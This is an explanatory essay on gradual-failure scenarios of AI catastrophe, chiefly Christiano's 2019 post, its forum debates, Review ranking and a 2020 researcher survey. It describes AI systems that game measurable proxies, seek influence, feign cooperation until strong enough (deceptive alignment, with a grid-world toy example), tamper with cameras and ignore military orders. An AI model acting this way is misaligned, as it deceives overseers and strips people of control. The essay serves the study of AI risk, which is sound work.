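# Delayed recognition of early gradual-failure stories of AI catastrophe

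## What is a gradual-failure story?

A gradual-failure story is an account of AI catastrophe in which people lose control of their society through many small steps, with no decisive takeover at the start. Firms, governments and households hand one task after another to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, and at some point find that they cannot take the tasks back. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, published several such stories on internet forums between 2019 and 2021. The best known is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Since 2025, researchers have written about a similar danger under the name "gradual disempowerment". This work began with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which lists Christiano's post among its forerunners.

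### The abrupt takeover

Writers on AI risk have more often described a fast catastrophe than a gradual one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for many years at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to make the faster picture standard. They started from an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates it as the claim that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result far exceeded any human. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this would happen quickly, and he and Yudkowsky debated it online in late 2008.

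Bostrom later put the idea into a small equation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a human team of fixed size does the work and recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence rises at a steady rate. If the system takes over the work, its own intelligence adds to the optimization power, and the gains compound. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster still.

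"Takeoff" is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slower takeoff leaves people more time to respond.

The argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* takes speed to be the main support for Bostrom's claim that the first superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it. If the machine goes from human level to far beyond it within days, existing institutions have no time to hold it back. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, ran a reading group on Bostrom's book. One full session, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), covered the chapter on that advantage.

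The last ingredient is a wrong goal. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagines someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, except that humans get to make the first move. On this view, safety mostly depends on getting one machine right before anyone switches it on.

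In a gradual-failure story, people gradually lose control through thousands of systems and decisions rather than to a single machine. Each decision is defensible when somebody makes it, and there may be no date on which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. "Gradual" describes how the failure begins, but Christiano's 2019 post allows for a sudden and violent collapse late in the process. The line between this story and the single-machine stereotype is not sharp, and Christiano conceded that with a fast enough takeoff events would look more like the stereotype.

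### Proxies and intentions

Some of the vocabulary of these stories is older than AI. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Police forces count reported crimes because nobody can count safety directly. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking what people care about once they have a reason to try to improve the proxy itself. A teacher whose pay depends on exam scores will drill pupils on old exam papers, and the scores will go up whether or not the pupils learn more. The law matters for AI because machine learning is a very powerful way of optimizing whatever people can measure.

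Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its user or operator wants. An assistant who books the wrong flight by mistake is still aligned in this sense, but one who books a more expensive flight to earn a commission is not, even if the trip goes well. When there is one system and one user, researchers also call this single-single alignment. The writers disagree about how much intent alignment would solve. Christiano offered the 2019 post as a picture of what happens if intent alignment fails, while Kulveit and colleagues hold that achieving it would not be enough.

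### Slow ruin before 2019

Christiano wrote in the 2019 post that none of its concerns were new. Two earlier works support this, and the first is the same paper that contains the solar-system calculator.

Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorts these risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops beyond its present form. In a shriek, it does develop, but achieves only a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a successor civilisation arises but drifts "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have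 all but disappeared.

The badly programmed superintelligence is among the bangs. The leading whimper comes from competition, and Bostrom explains the reasoning in an eleven-step appendix, which he offers as "a suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. Humans evolve slowly because their generations are long. Machine intelligences and "uploads", minds copied from brains into computers, could reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them would be quick. Some of these beings, which Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on pursuits that bring no economic return, while others would put everything into productive activity. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists would keep what they own but shrink as a share of the whole. Without such rights, they would probably die out. The winners might not do anything a human would care about, and they might not even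 be conscious.

A tax on the non-hobbyists could reverse the pressure. But societies without the tax would outcompete those with it, so it works only if it applies to everyone. Bostrom therefore thinks the only escape may be a "singleton", one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. This remedy is awkward because it requires the kind of unrivalled power that makes an abrupt takeover frightening.

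This chain of events can happen without a villain or a moment of conquest, which makes it recognisably an early version of the later stories. It is much more remote than they are, since it centres on a posthuman civilisation rather than offices and police departments. Bostrom still thought it should weigh heavily in long-term strategy, because choices made soon might determine whether the process could ever be stopped.

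*Ascended Economy?*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), starts with a single company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business, and each change raises profits. Later a fund controlled by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials to other companies of the same kind. Once this has happened everywhere, the economy can dig mines, build factories and post excellent growth figures without benefiting anyone.

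Alexander was not sure that it could happen. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones to companies that sell to humans, and so on, so demand should always lead back to people. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders. But the essay suggests that this link to people could be lost by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another used mining robots to produce steel, and the two could keep trading without a human customer. Or there might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and any person, each serving the next slightly wrongly, with the errors adding up. The essay gives a modest real precedent, in which two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. A reader named Graeme objected in the comments that seven billion consumers create a lot of inertia, and that machines can take charge only as fast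 as people let them.

Alexander thought law would not help much either. A superintelligent company with a profit goal and a list of prohibitions would look for a loophole and find it, so the political problem of regulating companies would become the technical problem of giving AI the right goals. Although he had worked out this gradual scenario in detail, Alexander did not expect it to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it.

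Christiano's post followed three years later, in March 2019, and described AI systems that pursue measurable goals and others that seek influence. In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and stop serving humans, much like Alexander's steel and robot firms. Christiano published a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the same year. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that replacing human labour and thought can disempower humanity even if no AI system seeks power.

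### How LessWrong marks a post's standing

The 2019 and 2021 stories appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites run by the same team. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about clear reasoning, and many of its readers came to share his interest in AI. The Alignment Forum serves researchers, and their posts there automatically appear on LessWrong too. Neither site has journal editors or referees, so posts don't gain standing by passing peer review.

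Karma is the most visible sign of recognition. Readers vote posts up or down, and LessWrong asks them to upvote what they want to see more of. Some votes count more than others. According to a table by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth between one and 16 points, and a user needs 500,000 karma to reach the maximum. A post from the Alignment Forum also has a second score, which only users with voting rights on that forum can change. Both scores are running totals, so they don't show whether an old post's votes came in the first week or five years later. This limits what karma can show about delay.

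The moderators curate about three posts a week, choosing ones they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or important. They mark each with a star and email it to subscribers. There were more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half of them open the email.

The yearly Review is deliberately slower, with users voting on posts that are at least a year old. When the neighbouring Effective Altruism Forum borrowed the format, *Effective Altruism: The First Decade* quoted LessWrong's reason for the wait, which is that after a year the excitement has faded but people still remember how an idea affected them. The announcement of the Review for 2024's posts, *Are we full of bullshit?*, gives the current rules. A post needs two positive votes to leave the first round. Users then spend a month discussing the posts and writing short assessments, and any post with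 at least one assessment goes to the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give strength 9 to eleven posts before the site starts scaling the votes down. The rules have changed over the years, and the Review of 2019's posts opened with written nominations.

*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Votes from 363 people put fifty posts, about one in a hundred of those written, in the "Best of LessWrong" collection. *2019 Review* notes that the organisers found little correlation between Review rankings and karma in either of the first two Reviews. A high place is therefore a considered second opinion, though only from people who still use the forum and care enough to vote, and it does not establish that a post is true. One commenter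 under the 2024 announcement complained that the process selects posts worth praising without trying to falsify them. Another replied that anyone who wants a list of overrated posts can look for those with high karma and poor Review results.

By this measure, Christiano's story was recognised quickly. In February 2021, less than two years after the post appeared, LessWrong announced that its voters had ranked it first among the posts of 2019. The post won its forum's highest honour at the first opportunity, so it does not fit the usual sense of delayed recognition, in which a work gets little attention for years and then a great deal. The field that now cites it as a forerunner took shape only in 2025. If any recognition came late, it was of another kind, from other readers, or for one of the other stories.

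## What does the 2019 post "What failure looks like" argue?

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called an abrupt takeover the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe and wrote *What failure looks like* to offer a picture he thought more realistic. The post is about a ten-minute read, with no data or formal model. In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but society drifts away from what its members want. In Part II, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Christiano expected the two problems to interact.

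Both parts describe what could happen if intent alignment fails. In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wei Dai, whom Christiano thanks in the post for one of its examples, at first missed the condition and thought the post was about AI risk in general. Wei Dai partly blamed a formatting bug on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

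### Part I: getting what you measure

Suppose someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and see which ones work, or build a model of Bob and search it for a message that will. Either method suits any goal whose results can soon be measured. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is different. No quick experiment reveals the answer, so the helper has to understand why the advice is good. Christiano lists similar pairs of goals, such as raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

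People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. The post argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best, in institutions that already lean towards measurable goals. Meanwhile, human thought and discussion about the future become weaker relative to reasoning shaped by trial and error. Christiano later agreed that AI could improve people's ability to steer the future in many ways, but he still expected human reasoning to lose out to automated reasoning.

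Crime figures, one of the post's examples, show how a proxy comes apart from its target. The numbers here are invented. A city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the official figure is 5,000. That figure depends on two things:

crimes reported = crimes committed × share reported

The city lets an AI system choose policing policy and scores it on reported crimes alone.

| Policy (invented figures) | Crimes committed | Share reported | Crimes reported |
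|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Better patrols | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| A longer report form | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| A longer form, pressure on victims, fewer patrols | 11,000 | 30% | 3,300 |

Better patrols are the only change that makes anybody safer, but they score worst of the three. The winning policy cuts the official figure by 34% while crime rises by 10%. A given percentage cut in either factor improves the score equally, so the system will favour whichever is easier to cut. A police chief might try two or three policies a year and be ashamed of the last one. Software could simulate thousands, and the more it tries, the more likely it is to find one that lowers the figure without lowering crime.

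People would notice, at least at first. Donald Hobson made this point in the comments on *What failure looks like*, using nearly the same example. If a system lengthened the report form, people would quickly see what it was doing, and they would have to patch it many times before it found a trick that nobody spotted. Christiano expects a phase like this, in which people improve the proxies and ban the worst methods. The invented city might start scoring its system on a yearly survey of victims. The survey would then be the new proxy, and the system could search for whatever makes people tell a pollster that they feel safe.

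As society grows more complicated, finding better measures becomes too hard for people, so they leave that to trial and error too. This search also optimizes for some measurable goal, perhaps over a longer period. Eventually, millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals resist large reforms. By then companies make much of their profit by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors own shares in these companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers mislead them into thinking they are having an effect.

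Christiano argues that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public senses that something is off and pushes for reform, mostly in the wrong direction. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether the situation is bad, because for a while everyone really is getting richer and the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Someone could reasonably ask whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper"; Bostrom had used the word "whimper" in 2002.

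### Part II: systems that seek influence

Some patterns tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large system, it tends to spread unless it has competition or somebody suppresses it.

Machine learning could produce patterns of this kind by selection. Training searches through a vast number of policies, which are rules for turning what a system observes into what it does, and keeps adjusting the ones that score well. Developers hope this yields a policy that pursues the goal they intended, but a policy that understands its situation and seeks influence would also score well, because a good score is a way to gain influence. Four years after the post, a reader named Erich Grunewald found this circular, since training rewards performance on the objective, not influence. Christiano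 replied that a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run could reason that it needs a good score to get them, and training could select it because it then scores well.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear. Very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intended. The gradual pace of training offers some reassurance, because a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if its goal was still slightly off by then, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as effectively as a small correction to the goal. Overall, he considers it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried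 hard to prevent it.

Testing might not help, and a careless test could make things worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking behavior to an immune system, which works only while it has some advantage in knowledge over its target. Once AI systems can outthink people, only an automated immune system could keep up, and it would face the same selection pressure.

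In the early years the influence-seeking systems do good work, such as making money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice, because being useful gains them influence. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from switching it off. These incidents could serve as warnings, but if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

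The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what follows a catastrophe than from behaving well. The catastrophe would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and worsen the shock, which pushes others into conditions unlike anything in their training, so they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of.

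Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", but he also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, matched these steps to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. In Part II, though, the turn happens across many systems in a society that already runs on AI.

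### How long the slow part lasts

Christiano's comments suggest that the "slow-rolling catastrophe" in the opening of *What failure looks like* could be shorter than the decades the phrase implies. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of explosive technological growth, so people might lose control of society in a short time. He wrote that if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) by 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year of things going badly wrong.

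Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading in this respect, especially in its last sentence, which mentions humanity spreading through the stars. He had focused on the slow phase because it contains people's last chances to act. The story's many small steps need not take long. If AI improved fast enough, he expected essentially the same problems to play out inside a single laboratory.

### Vox and the robot armies

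Dylan Matthews wrote about the post for Vox and took "influence" in Part II to mean influence over people, the kind a startup founder needs with investors. On this reading, Part I ends in human irrelevance rather than extinction. After the collapse in Part II, persuasive machines remain and give advice that some people follow.

Carl Shulman argued in a comment on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers", who were coming away with the impression that the story contained no robot armies. In Shulman's view, AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling or creating military force, and eventually even a united humanity could not fight back.

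Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake about Part II. He considered military control a central example of "influence" and admitted that the word didn't bring it to mind, but he still preferred "influence" to "power", which he found less specific. He was reluctant to emphasize an army because he expected failure to come before any robot army could beat a united humanity. He thought a reader who pictured a clean war might conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem. Shulman replied that AI ends up in control of the means of force either way, and that readers should know where the story ends as well as how it gets there. Christiano then accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by the passage about ignored military orders.

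Christiano and Shulman did not resolve their disagreement about Part I. Christiano thought people could probably build systems that actually avoid killing anyone, for instance by having them choose actions likely to lead to videos that people would rate as acceptable. When people lost control, the videos would still look fine. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about how such a system could tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failures. Since he expected people to succeed overall, these were near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent killing and tampering for a long time.

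Shulman doubted that such a halfway state would last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost everything.

Shulman was right about the post's wording. AI control of the military comes up only near the end, so readers could easily mistake the gradual catastrophe for a peaceful one.

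### Objections and replies

Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make any of this worse. He argued that people, especially in organisations, already chase what is easy to measure and companies already seek influence, but societies usually keep these tendencies in check to some degree. He suspected that the bias towards measurable goals was a limitation of current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system could pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of methods that try many things and do more of what works. He agreed that AI need not be like this, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that getting past the limitation would, in some sense, require solving alignment.

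This is a reasonable answer to the point about general intelligence, since a system could understand a goal without pursuing it. It doesn't settle whether AI makes the old problem better or worse on balance. Rohin Shah somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could also use AI to strengthen human reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the post simply described current events.

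Richard Ngo objected to the collapse in Part II. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai offered several reasons why a catastrophe might still benefit the systems. They might expect humans to coordinate to take back their lost influence, or see a chance to seize what humans own. Humans might also give them more power in the hope of ending the crisis. Wei Dai added that the systems would not need a firm pact, since many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century without one. Wei Dai thought today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they don't see what they would gain.

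Ngo still thought coordination was the crux. In Ngo's view, a group of systems each about as powerful as a company would struggle to bring down society if other systems opposed them, but systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. Wei Dai asked whether AI wouldn't eventually become that powerful. Ngo replied that it probably would, but that a lot depended on messy details such as how many powerful systems were mostly aligned. Ngo mainly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way. After rereading the post later, Ngo gave the scenario less credence than before, and found the post too vague to tell whether an unrecoverable failure would require AI to control armies or only basic infrastructure.

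Wei Dai had a more general worry, which was that a vivid story sticks in the mind and readers come to think it is the main danger, or the only one. Wei Dai listed five others:

- AI-powered persuasion drives everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of humans settle the universe with their AIs' help and build bad utopias.
- A country lets its automated companies merge until one AI runs the whole economy, and that AI then takes over.
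- AI systems lock in a flawed version of human values.
- The old abrupt takeover happens after all.

Christiano regarded the merged economy and the abrupt takeover as factors that would make his story worse, and the other three as problems separate from intent alignment. Wei Dai was not convinced, because mass persuasion looked like an extreme case of Part I. Christiano had chosen a "business as usual" story so that people could distinguish objections to the whole idea of AI risk from objections to an aggravating factor, such as war or very fast progress. That is a good reason to tell the story without a fast takeoff, but it doesn't help readers who remember only the story.

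### What kind of AI is in Part I?

Part I caused more confusion than Part II. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) summarised Part I as a story about "special-purpose AI". Sam Clarke, who also found Part I more confusing, published a clarification in September 2020. In January 2021, Ngo returned to Part I at length in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, again reading it as a story about limited systems that optimise simple measures in one field.

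On that reading, the argument has an obvious flaw. Ngo asked how anyone could train a narrow system on whether a type of extortion would lead to an arrest months later, or how a law enforcement system would keep surveys from exposing its failures. To do these things against human opposition, a system would need to reason about as generally as a person, and a system that general should be able to learn goals that are hard to measure. Ngo also doubted that anyone would be under much pressure to hand over control, because the biggest technology companies have large cash reserves and governments can punish companies for serious harm. Ngo complained that the public case for such an exceptional claim consisted of half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up.

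Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness, and that the systems in both parts understand the world in detail. Developers do the trial and error, because they don't understand what a system is doing and have to choose among systems by their results. He also wasn't assuming fiercer competition. As measurable goals become relatively easier to achieve, whoever pursues them ends up with more of the world's resources.

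This moved the dispute to how a system's motives carry over from training to longer and less familiar tasks. Ngo distinguished between measurements easy enough to use in training and the much more laborious ones people can use to judge a system already at work. For example, thousands of researchers might spend years studying the most powerful systems, and Ngo saw little reason for a system to have learned to fool them if nobody had trained it on their findings.

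Christiano thought this gap was smaller, since developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. He also thought both sorts of measurement were basically alike, whereas people could not even cleanly define "what we really want". He would argue to pessimists that people who really tried had at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting a system whose motives carried over well, and to optimists that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. By the end Ngo was "much more sympathetic" to the argument, though still doubtful about parts of it. Christiano agreed that the question was critical and that his post had not really explored it.

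In July 2020, Ben Pace tried to make the post easier to follow with a summary that cut it to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth. He called Part I "failure by loss of control" and Part II "failure by enemy action". A later comment under the summary, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, draws on Christiano's replies to Ngo and instead distinguishes the parts by what the AI systems learn from training. In both parts, the systems take control of humanity's future and are equally capable of acting on goals. In Part I they learn to produce high scores or to look helpful to the people who rate them, while in Part II they learn to seek influence and behave cooperatively until they no longer need to.

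Human feedback would not necessarily fix Part I, because a system can learn to earn good ratings without doing what the raters want. People who later tried to replace such systems might be unable to. Under *What failure looks like*, a commenter named Mau quotes a remark in which Christiano describes catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking", which he considers the main way the problem gets locked in. Christiano also told Ngo that the whimper might end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised even to fight back.

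## How was the 2019 post received in its first years?

The people who argued with Christiano in the comments took the post seriously, and so did LessWrong's moderators. The moderator Oliver Habryka promoted *What failure looks like* to the curated list, praised both the argument and the discussion under it, and expected the two to "function as a reference-work for quite a while". His prediction was a good one, since LessWrong lists 148 other posts that mention the post, though some mention it only briefly and one is a fundraising appeal for the site.

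Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment* and a founder of the later field, commented on the post early, years before 2025. He gave reasons for "some careful optimism" about both parts. On Part I, he suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world, in which case a set of proxies could represent what people care about. On Part II, he suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than doing the task, so developers could partly suppress it by penalising systems for using more. He suspected that something similar keeps many human minds stable, but didn't know whether either idea would hold for much more capable systems.

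### First place, with reservations

Eighty-eight people voted on 116 posts from 2019. *2019 Review* gives the ranking from the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, whose votes the moderators weighted more heavily when choosing essays for a book. Christiano's post came first, ahead of the introduction to a series on how trained systems can acquire goals of their own. Participation was 30% to 80% higher than the year before, depending on the measure, but the ranking still reflects the votes of only 61 experienced users of one forum.

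The book appeared in December 2021 as a set of small volumes called *The Engines of Cognition*. According to LessWrong's *Book Launch*, the editors chose most of the essays from the top-voted posts and put Christiano's in the volume "Failure".

The post's nominators and reviewers liked it for different reasons. Rohin Shah acknowledged that it had little concrete detail, but found even its abstract stories much more compelling than the usual ones, in which the world tends to ignore the problem. He especially valued Part II because it described the kind of scenario he was personally trying to prevent.

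Zack Davis valued the post because Yudkowsky's readers had long thought about abrupt takeovers, and Christiano showed how the same dangers might play out in a society that AI had already changed. Davis called Part I a "dark mirror" of a more hopeful essay Christiano had written in 2013. Davis could make little sense of Part II on a first reading, but by the time of the Review understood it as the treacherous turn happening piecemeal in many systems across society.

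A user called orthonormal paired the post with a summary of the views of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Orthonormal considered both essential, partly because they contrasted with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda. Orthonormal thought the main disagreement was over how likely researchers were to succeed by adapting current methods.

Another reviewer, niplav, had first read the post only six months earlier, after seeing several people refer to it as a newer and better alternative to stories of a sudden takeoff. Niplav preferred Part I, and had often cited it when explaining how attention-grabbing technology already affects people. Like Richard Ngo, niplav doubted that the systems in Part II would coordinate well enough. Niplav added that each system would have a reason to turn on people before the others did, although an early attempt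 would give people a chance to respond. Niplav still thought Part II held up fairly well, and ended the review by asking for links to earlier work, such as Goodhart's law, and for somebody else to flesh out the idea.

Ngo read the post a second time around then and became less confident in Part II. He was looking for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote, and found the passage on cascading failures too vague about what the systems would be doing and how closely they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

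So the voters gave first place to a post that even some admirers considered a sketch, and they disagreed about which half was better. Voters could also value the post without expecting events to unfold as it described.

### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey from a few months before the vote gives better evidence of what researchers believed. Sam Clarke, who wrote the clarification of Part I, conducted it in August 2020 with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, and they published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, some independent and the rest at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Of these, 75 (56%) responded.

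The researchers asked survey respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible, with a sixth option for everything else.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. |
| Christiano's Part II | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence. Once capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence. |
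| Christiano's Part I | AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence, without either scenario above. |
| War | People fight a war that ends in catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI. |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind. |

The median answers for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5% each, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. A few very large answers made the means higher, at 18% for Part I, 16% for Part II, 16% for "Superintelligence" and 25% for "other". Only 17 months after Christiano published the post, his two stories together had about a third of the total, twice as much as "Superintelligence", the scenario that had dominated the field for years.

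The medians were close, but respondents disagreed a great deal. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario also had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at 5% or below and a quarter at 20% or above. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

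These are conditional probabilities, so they show how people divided up the possible catastrophes and not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. To get the probability of a scenario, one has to multiply:

probability of the scenario = probability of an AI catastrophe × the scenario's share of such catastrophes

Respondents who gave Part II a larger share of the risk did not necessarily think it more likely, because their estimates of the total risk differed. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and gives Part II half of it, while another puts the chance at 50% and gives Part II a tenth. The second thinks Part II is ten times as likely as the first does (5% against 0.5%), despite giving it a fifth of the share. Scott Alexander discussed the unpublished full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, and reported that the median respondent put the chance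 of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A typical respondent therefore probably gave Part I and Part II a one or two per cent chance each.

The conditional figures can still show how a story ranked against its rivals, which is what matters for the question of delay, but the survey's wording affects that ranking. Christiano expected his two problems to interact, yet the survey counted a world as Part I only if it did not also end in Part II or "Superintelligence". A respondent who expected a slow loss of control to end in a sudden collapse would have assigned that probability to Part II. The Part I figure therefore covers only failures that stay gradual to the end, and it probably understates how many people expected a failure to begin gradually.

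The question about causes had a flaw too. One reader pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if one had been built in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and a respondent remembered being unsure about it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised readers to take the results cautiously and wrote that they would do many things differently in a second survey.

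They also asked whether respondents had changed their minds, and 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they found a fast takeoff less plausible, because a scenario's share also shrinks when people come to expect another disaster to happen first. But attention had clearly spread beyond the classic story. Alexander was surprised that it hadn't moved further, towards war and misuse, since people could do terrible things with AI well before anything stranger became possible.

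All five scenarios in the survey had similar probabilities, but "Superintelligence" had received "far more scrutiny than the others". Most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review. Clarke and his colleagues, who organised the survey, urged researchers to work out the neglected scenarios in more detail. They thought plenty of easy progress could be made, but allowed that the disagreement might also be a sign that progress was hard.

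### How other researchers used the post

Researchers began citing the post almost at once. In June 2019, three months after it appeared, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues cited it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, whose introduction later came second in the Review. The paper is about "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended. If such a system worked out that a bad score would lead training to change it, it would have a reason to behave well until the threat of change had passed. Hubinger and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment".

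A toy example shows how an agent could benefit from this. The agent moves around a small grid five times. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at the start, training replaces its goal and it gets to B once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three runs. The paper then uses Christiano's cascade of failures to illustrate what would happen if many deceptive systems behaved this way in a society that depended on them. A footnote identifies his "influence-seeking systems" with deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers.

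This gave Part II a more exact mechanism but narrowed the idea. Christiano had written that his concern did not depend on the details of machine learning. The dangerous patterns could arise inside one computer or be spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents", with engineers tweaking automated companies by trial and error. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about the single-computer case.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report made public in April 2021, cites the post in its first footnote, along with Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and five others who had worried about existential risk from AI. Carlsmith breaks the danger down into six claims, from the feasibility of advanced AI to the permanent loss of human power, and multiplies his probabilities for them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% a year later. Like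 Christiano's, Carlsmith's argument relies less than most earlier ones on a very fast takeoff or on one actor dominating the world.

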